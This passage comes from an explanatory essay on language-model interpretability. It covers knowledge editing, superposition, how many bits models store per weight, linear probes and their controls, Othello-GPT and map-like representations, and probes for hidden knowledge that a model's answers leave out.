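Newer methods improve on this partly by supplying the consequences of an edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing the American president from Biden to Trump. The method uses logical rules to generate facts that should also change, such as the first lady, and lists others that should stay fixed, such as the capital and the currency. This is a sensible way to update a model, but if editors have to write out the consequences, the original edit evidently didn't change whatever the network uses to answer questions about them.

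Models can also fail at two-step questions about facts nobody has edited, so low scores don't prove that a network stores each consequence separately. A fairer test would only use chains of facts that the model could follow before the edit. Still, these results count against the idea that a fact is an item someone can remove whole. Editing can change the answer to a question and its paraphrases with modest side effects, but it leaves much of what a person would infer from that answer unchanged.

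### Superposition

Even if researchers knew which matrix to look at, they would have trouble interpreting its numbers. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as being about music. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

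A network can represent five features with a vector of two numbers by giving each feature a direction in a regular pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. Measuring the vector along each of the five directions gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only feature 1 remains, at 0.69.

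If features 1 and 3 are present together, each one's reading falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same subtraction then leaves only feature 2, which wasn't present. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 8% of cases. If each is present 1% of the time, this falls to about 0.1%. Superposition therefore suits rare features, which include most facts, because most facts are irrelevant to most sentences. It also gets easier with more dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

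The pentagon shows why a reader can learn so little from a single weight. The first of the two numbers is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A weight of 2 that multiplies this number therefore contributes 2, 0.62 or −1.62 depending on which feature is present, so it doesn't belong to any one feature. The residual stream also has no special set of axes. If someone rotated all the vectors and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would behave identically with different numbers in its matrices.

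Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. The rows Geva and colleagues examined in 2020 had several patterns each, which is consistent with superposition, though other explanations are possible. A toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) had 1,000 features and tended to represent each one either almost fully or hardly at all. It tended to represent frequent features better. If real networks do the same with facts, some rare facts will be missing from the weights altogether.

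A network with superposition can still be readable in principle, because its directions may have clear meanings even where single numbers don't. Researchers try to find these directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an MLP layer's own keys and values are almost as readable as an autoencoder's directions. If so, either superposition makes these layers less hard to read than the toy models suggest, or autoencoders undo less of it than people hoped.

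### How much fits

Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight comes from models they trained on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so they knew how much information there was to learn. A university drawn from a list of 300, for example, carries log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. If a trained model gives the right university a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the model has learned 7.2 bits. Each person's details came to 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li added up what each model had learned and divided by its number of weights.

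Models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored 2 to 2.3 bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training data was junk, models stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge at 100 appearances. Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced this loss to a factor of two.

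Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per weight by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can only lower its loss by memorising them. The amount memorised is the information in the strings minus what someone would still need to reconstruct them with the model's help. If a random token carries 11 bits and the model gives it a probability of one quarter, 2 bits are still needed, so the model has memorised 9. They trained models on larger and larger sets until the total amount memorised stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

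Allen-Zhu and Li's figure counts only the facts, although their models also had to learn the English around them, while Morris and colleagues' figure counts every token in their random strings. This can't fully explain the gap between the results, because Allen-Zhu and Li also got about 2 bits per parameter with artificial records that all used the same sentence template. Training may matter as well. Morris and colleagues trained until their models could memorize no more, while Allen-Zhu and Li fixed the number of times each fact appeared, but Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that more than 1,000 appearances would help much.

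*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 3.6 bits per weight as a refinement of the earlier estimate of 2, and gives a range of 2 to 4. It seems better to keep the two figures separate and use 2 for facts. The figure varies even for random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per weight in an experiment modelled on that of Morris and colleagues.

By any of these estimates, a network stores its knowledge densely. Allen-Zhu and Li could round each weight to 8 bits without losing any facts, so 2 bits of knowledge per weight is a quarter of the most that such weights could hold. They inferred that the knowledge must be stored very compactly across all the layers. A birth date in their data carries 16 bits, the capacity of about eight weights, but it isn't necessarily stored in eight particular weights.

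A model's capacity to memorise also limits what anyone can find in its weights. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose training text is about 7 terabytes. At the estimated 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less of those passages as they learned general patterns. Someone who reads the weights of a large model can therefore expect to find patterns and often-repeated facts, but not most of the details that appeared only once or twice.

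## Whether probes find a model of the world or create one

Networks store facts so densely in their weights that most researchers start with the activations instead and train a probe on them. Probes have recovered board positions from a network trained only on lists of moves, and latitudes from one trained only on text. Some researchers think these results reveal parts of a model of the world that the network built because it helps with prediction. Sceptics suspect that the researchers supplied the board or the map through their labels, and that the probe learned to reproduce it.

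### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. The researcher runs sentences through the network, records the vector h for each word at one layer, and pairs it with the word's correct part of speech. A linear probe then computes

probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a matrix with one row for each part of speech, b holds one number for each, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row of A is a direction in the space of activations, so the noun score is high when h points along the noun row. Training adjusts A and b in small steps to raise the probability of the correct labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences left out of the training.

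For a quantity such as latitude, researchers often use ridge regression, which chooses the direction w that minimises

Σ (y − w · h)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the true latitude and w · h is the predicted one. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples. Researchers also train probes to separate true statements from false ones and to rank candidate answers, and the same doubts apply to those probes.

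### What a probe can learn from its labels

The vector at a word's position usually identifies the word. A probe can therefore memorise from its labels that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the network never sorts words into these groups. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed testing for this by giving every distinct word a random tag, so that "table" might count as an adverb in every sentence. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang called predicting the random tags a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

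They tried it on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and let the probe memorise almost all the random ones. Even the linear probe memorised many of them. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, switches off random parts of it during training, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

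Selectivity can also change what a researcher concludes about the network. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may be slightly ahead in accuracy because it identifies words more clearly, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

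Later researchers adapted the control to other shortcuts. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tested models on geography. It shuffled the correct answers among the examples and measured the percentage by which a probe's error fell when it was trained on the real answers instead. If a probe misplaces cities by 2,000 km on average with shuffled answers and by 400 km with real ones, its error has fallen by 80%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would help when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. To account for this shortcut, the control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat that control, on average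 by 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Random tags are an imperfect test, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. A random tag depends on which word it belongs to, and activations contain information about the word's identity, so the score partly measures how well the network preserves that information.

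### What processing cannot add

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more basic objection. They measured what a representation R tells us about a property T by its mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. In the English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits using the activations of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words.

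A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain information about parts of speech that the sentence lacks. If different sentences always produce different activations, no information is lost either. The activations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, whatever the network has learned. The same is true of a board game, because a list of moves determines the position. Any network that preserves the list contains the board in this sense, and a powerful enough probe could work out the position from the network's activations.

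Pimentel and colleagues concluded that limiting the size of a probe makes no sense when measuring information, since the best probe gives the best estimate. They also objected to penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They argued that a probe can still show how easy the information is to extract, though they had no rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

Ease of extraction is also the relevant measure of what a network has learned. A list of moves doesn't show the position directly, so someone has to replay the moves to find it. If a linear probe can find the position in the activations, the network must have done much of the work of computing it. A linear probe also reads the activations much as later layers do, so it is a reasonable choice even though a larger probe would extract more information.

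The comparison should also include something simpler than the trained network. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and by just 0.16 bits in English. Most of what a probe found in BERT was therefore available from the words alone.

A network with random weights is another useful comparison. Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, looked for 78 molecular structures in the activations of models trained on written formulas. Training generally improved the probes' results, but ring structures were already easy to find in the first layer of untrained networks. The notation probably explains much of this, since atoms in aromatic rings are written in lowercase. Someone who probed only the trained models might have concluded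 that they had learned about rings during training.

### From a base model to its successors

If a probe finds something the network uses, it might keep working when developers train that network further. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with probes for harmful requests in four base models. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

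The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Even after a 35-degree rotation, the component along the old direction is still cos 35° ≈ 0.82 of its former length, which may be enough to separate safe and unsafe requests.

This shows that the probes detect something stable, but it could be shallow. Tsatsos therefore compared them with classifiers that used only the text of the request. His main test set made the comparison hard by including safe requests with alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. The probes beat the text classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC there, but by as little as 0.03 on a second set. In that second set, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the safe requests that sounded harmful. So the probes partly detected the appearance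 of harm, which can survive further training just as well as an understanding of harm would.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A causal test can show whether the network uses the information, which comparisons of this kind can't. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. The researchers train a linear probe for the property, remove the directions it relies on, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction w of length 1, removal means replacing each activation vector h with h − (w · h)w.

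Removing many directions would damage any network, so Elazar and colleagues also tested removing the same number of random directions. They did this at BERT's last layer, where word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
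| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could find the starts of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not make the model worse at predicting words. Across the six properties studied, which is a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much a property mattered for word prediction.

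In these runs the input included the word BERT had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so BERT may make slight use of phrase starts. It may also use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last one. The removal is also crude, since erasing the fine parts of speech took 585 directions, which must have removed other things as well.

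*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracks the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses as training proceeds. The study covers six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with eight copies of each size saved at different stages of training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with that of pushes in random directions. The effects did not clearly differ in 43 of the 48 copies. Pushing along the probe's direction made the answer worse in four copies, all from the first 2,000 steps, and better in one.

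The directions Xun tested hardly ever became causal. This result is more negative than the paper's subtitle, which describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal. The evidence comes only from narrow tasks about answer formats, and the replication on a second model family is weak by Xun's own rules. The earliest models had already trained for 1,000 steps, and the probes might have done nearly as well on an untrained network if they were picking up the wording of the prompts.

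A network may use a property even if pushing its activations along the probe's direction has little effect on its output. The probe finds a direction that separates its examples, but the network may use a different direction, with activations along the two usually varying together.

### A board from a list of moves

Othello-GPT passes the causal test much more convincingly. Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change many squares, and whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs placed long before.

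In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as A4 and H6, and the network wasn't given the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They trained another copy after excluding every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it couldn't have just memorised the games.

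"Emergent World Representations" trained probes to classify each square of an Othello board as empty, black or white from the activations of a network trained on game moves. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network (about 27%). Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. This partly answers the objection that a probe could work out the board itself from information in the activations, because a probe of the same size couldn't do so from an untrained network's activations.

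For a causal test, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the changed board. They compared its N most likely moves with the N legal ones and counted both missing and wrong moves. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised what to do on those boards, because no game in its training data led to them.

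Linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labeled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by color. Linear probe accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. Players alternate, so the direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, and a single linear probe for black can't work on both. They could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding the right direction at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

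A simpler, linear probe worked better than a complicated one, which strengthens the case that Othello-GPT represents the board. But the result also shows how much depends on the researcher's choice of labels. If Nanda and colleagues hadn't thought to ask whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, the network would have seemed not to represent the board linearly. Other properties that probes fail to find could also be there under labels that nobody has tried.

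Othello-GPT seems to combine a model of the board with shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, leaving 0.112 errors.

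In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven types of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and found that different models learned similar features. These results make it less likely that the board representation is a product of labels or of one particular network. Extending them to models trained on ordinary text is still a large step, because such text isn't the record of a single small world with exact rules.

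### Maps and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map in Llama 2, a family of base models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the locations of places it hadn't been trained on. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Probes for the death years of historical figures explained 84% of the variation.

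Adding a hidden layer to the probes or first asking the model for the location made little difference. The model apparently retrieves a place's location whenever it processes the name, much as GPT-2 retrieves many associations of a subject before it reaches the question.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out how a probe might produce such a map by itself. Suppose the network represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could learn from its labels to add 46 degrees of latitude for France and 36 for Japan. It would then put every place near the middle of its country, even though the network doesn't represent where the countries are.

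To test this, they trained probes on all countries but one and applied them to the missing country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was left out, still far better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error (from 0.115 to 0.119), while leaving out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance.

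Llama 2 therefore probably represents some geography beyond a list of countries, and the probes probably learn to convert it into degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence. A network that represents continents, climates and neighbouring countries could pass the same test without anything like a map. Names also contain clues, such as the ending "-grad", which suggests Russia. A text-only classifier like the one Tsatsos used would show how much these clues explain.

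The network may represent time along a curve rather than a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) revisits the data with the smallest Llama 2 model. Its method searches for functions of the year that the activations predict linearly, rather than fitting the year itself, so the timeline it finds can be curved. This may be closer to how the network represents time, but it also gives researchers more freedom to fit a shape, so results on held-out examples matter more.

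Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama 2 that respond to place or time, and used basic interventions to test their importance. But a neuron can matter for prediction without being part of a map, so this doesn't settle whether Llama 2 uses the map. A test like the one for Othello would move a city within the map and check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbours and time zones change to match.

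### Odds about a hidden process

A list of Othello moves determines the exact state of the board, but text usually leaves the state of the world uncertain. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests a prediction about what a network should represent when the state is uncertain.

A process repeats three steps forever: write 0, write 1, then write 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who starts reading at an arbitrary point can't tell which step comes next, but can work out the odds of each step, which are called a belief state. If the first digit they read is 0, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 0 and a 1/3 chance that it was the random digit. After 01, the next step is certain to be the random digit. After 10, the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

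The sequences 01 and 10 both make the next digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is always 0 if the sequence was 01, and is 1 three times out of four if it was 10. A network that represented only the odds for the next digit would treat the two sequences alike, while one that represented belief states would distinguish them.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For the main process in the paper, these points form a fractal. A linear map closely reproduced this fractal from the activations of a transformer trained only on the process's output, and the match was closer when the loss was lower. A linear map can stretch and rotate a cloud of points but can't give it such fine structure, so the labels alone don't explain the result.

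However, this process doesn't separate the two possibilities. It has three states and three symbols, and the probabilities for the next symbol determine the belief state, so a network that represented only its next prediction could show much the same pattern. The paper also examined a process in which different belief states can give the same next prediction, and found the geometry of these belief states spread over several layers. That is better evidence that the network represents more than the next token.

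### Taxi routes and orbits

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at behaviour instead of activations in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers then predicted legal turns almost perfectly, so by the usual standard the models had learned the streets.

The researchers then tested whether the networks' predictions fitted a single map. Two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations if the destination is the same, and routes to different intersections should eventually allow different ones. The networks often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the predictions implied, it included streets that don't exist and couldn't exist. The networks also did much worse when they had to take detours.

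In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted planets' positions accurately, and they then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to predict the forces acting on the planets. If the network had learned to predict orbits through Newton's law of gravitation, that small amount should have been enough for it to predict forces correctly. But the formula they found to fit its force predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

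### How both sets of results can hold

The studies measure success differently, which explains some of the conflict. Probes are usually scored on average accuracy, which can be high even when many of the decoded states contain an error. At 99.6% accuracy per square, a probe would get all 64 squares of an Othello board right only 77% of the time if its errors were independent. The taxi tests are stricter, because a single wrong turn can add an impossible street to the map. A network with a good but imperfect map could therefore score well with a probe and still look incoherent on the taxi tests.

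The results also depend on the training data. In the 2024 study, the Othello network trained on random games did well on the consistency tests, while the one trained on championship games did poorly. Li and colleagues had already found a similar difference. Their championship network predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best hidden-layer probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. There were far fewer championship games, which may explain much of the difference. But experts also avoid most legal moves, just as taxi drivers avoid most possible routes, so the training data contains few examples of unusual moves or routes. Taxi networks trained on random walks did better than those trained on sensible routes, which supports this explanation.

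Another reason is that next-token training rewards only distinctions that help with prediction. In the 2025 study, Othello networks fine-tuned on new tasks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This can be consistent with the finding by Nanda and colleagues that a probe could recover the whole board. The activations may contain the board but represent the set of legal moves more prominently, so fine-tuning picks up the moves first.

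The orbit result has a similar explanation. Predicting where a planet will go requires a description of its path, and Kepler described planetary orbits well decades before Newton explained them. A network that has learned the shapes of orbits has learned something true about planets, even if it doesn't represent force. The result is a strong reason not to infer from good predictions that a network has learned a particular theory, but it is weaker evidence that this network had no model of orbits at all.

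The disagreement is therefore partly about what "world model" means. Othello-GPT has one if the term means a set of variables that the network computes and uses in familiar situations. But if a world model must also stay coherent on unfamiliar routes and help answer new questions, neither good prediction nor a successful probe guarantees that a network has one.

To decide between the views in a given case, researchers could combine the two approaches on one network. They would train a probe for the taxi's location, test it on whole neighbourhoods left out of its training, and use shuffled labels and an untrained network as controls. They would then take two routes that end at different intersections but allow the same next turns, and replace the network's encoding of the location in the first run with the one from the second. If the network has a usable map, its predictions should follow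 the second location for the rest of the journey, including after a forced detour. If only the predictions for common routes change, the probe has found information the network uses, but the complete map exists only in the researchers' labels.

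## Whether the network holds more facts than its answers show

According to the reading view, a network holds facts that its answers leave out. Finding a board position or a latitude in the network's activations doesn't show this. Testing the claim requires a measure of knowledge that applies to both answers and activations.

### Knowledge as a count of pairs

Gekhman and colleagues built their measure from pairs of answers. They collect right and wrong candidate answers to a question and give each candidate a score. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

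K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Suppose a question has two right candidate answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three wrong ones. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If the model's output probabilities rank three pairs correctly, K is 0.50. If a probe on the activations ranks five correctly, K is 0.83.

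By this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if some score from its activations gives a clearly higher average K than every score from its outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores. The first was the probability that the model produces the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "correct". This third score is the hardest for a probe to beat, because a model may recognise an answer that it would rarely produce.

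The researchers had Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answer about 1,700 questions from memory. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author, which are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one by hand if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions. Another language model marked the candidates as right or wrong. Its accuracy was above 99%, but high accuracy is easy to reach when most candidates are plainly wrong, and about 9% of the manufacturers it marked as right were wrong.

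One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
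| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, which is all that K measures, though "Volvo" only narrowly beats "BMW Group". But it gives every candidate less than 0.5, so anyone who used it to judge the answers one at a time would reject all six.

Across the three models and four kinds of question, the probe beat the best output score in all 12 comparisons. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, gave 12.5%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than the other two output scores, and without it Llama's gap would have been considerably larger.

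Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) had already reported something similar in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They probed activations at the answer tokens and found that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. But a probe that scores answers one at a time may only detect that the model is unsure, and a model can encode that an answer is wrong without encoding the right one. Comparing candidate answers to the same question avoids much of this problem.

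### Answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure drops to 7.2% if we also require the model to have given the right answer a probability below 1%.

How Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe makes this more convincing. Its examples of right answers were ones the model gave when picking the most likely token at each step. If the probe learned anything from likelihood, it learned to prefer likely answers, but the answers at issue here were very unlikely.

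But the practical gain was small. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they picked the most likely token at each step. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the right answer was always included among the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer. The probe is therefore useful for checking a suggested answer, but not for finding an unknown one.

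### The probe's head start

The comparison may have been unfair because the probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer marked, while the output scores had no training.

Gekhman and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that the probe had learned facts from its training labels that helped with the test questions. They kept the people, products and works in the test questions out of the training questions, and they trained other classifiers on the text of the questions and answers alone. These classifiers got 49% to 51% right on a test where guessing gives 50%, while the probe got 64%.

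The probe could also have learned from the labels how to weigh information that the outputs contain too. To test this, researchers could train a classifier on the same 2,000 questions but give it only output scores, perhaps from several wordings of each question. The study did not do this, and it used one wording per question. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge. But a better output score might also find more, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than 40%.

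The same doubt applies to multiple-choice questions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes, one trained to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore carry information about both the right option and the model's choice, but the first probe, unlike the model, learned from marked answers.

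Some probes may not need the activations much. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers to logic questions. It picked a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, compared with an average of 23 for random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it ran into the token limit, picked a correct answer for 35. This is less of a problem when the answers are short names, which offer fewer such clues.

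### Answers hidden by a cut-off

A model can also seem to lack knowledge because it favours one answer too strongly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether the conclusions of 1,200 logical arguments followed. Half the arguments were valid, and a single change had made the other half invalid. The model answered yes every time, so it scored 50%. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on forms of argument left out of the probe's training.

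Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the model's output probabilities. The log-odds of yes against no were usually higher for valid conclusions, and separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. Invalid conclusions lowered the odds of yes, but yes always remained more likely than no. When Villuri and colleagues moved the log-odds cut-off for yes, accuracy rose to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples first had almost the same effect (82%). In a related model with 8 billion weights, the probe's lead over the log-odds shrank to 0.008.

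Villuri and colleagues' conclusion that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the outputs seems too strong for the facts that Gekhman and colleagues studied. K depends only on the order of the scores, so moving a cut-off can't change it. Asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct also ranks candidates by the same kind of log-odds, and the probe still beat that method every time. Judging logic also differs from recalling facts, because an argument contains everything needed to judge it. A probe that Villuri and colleagues trained on a different company's model judged the same arguments even better (0.99), and it can't have done so by reading the first model's knowledge.

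Comparing the log-odds with a probe helps diagnose why a model answers badly. If the log-odds rank the answers well, the model only needs a different cut-off. If the probe ranks them well and the log-odds don't, the model has information that isn't reflected in its output. If both do badly, there is nothing for a linear probe to recover. Villuri and colleagues found an example of the last case when they asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, the log-odds had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance.

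### Facts that need the right context

The best evidence for the eliciting view comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which doesn't use activations. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues asked whether models fail on facts because they never stored them or because they can't retrieve them. Three of the researchers, including Gekhman, also worked on the probe study.

The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 100 words on average, and had it either continue the sentence or answer a question. The model passed if more than half of its answers were right on either task. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass on all four questions asked without the article, two in the same direction as the text and two in reverse.

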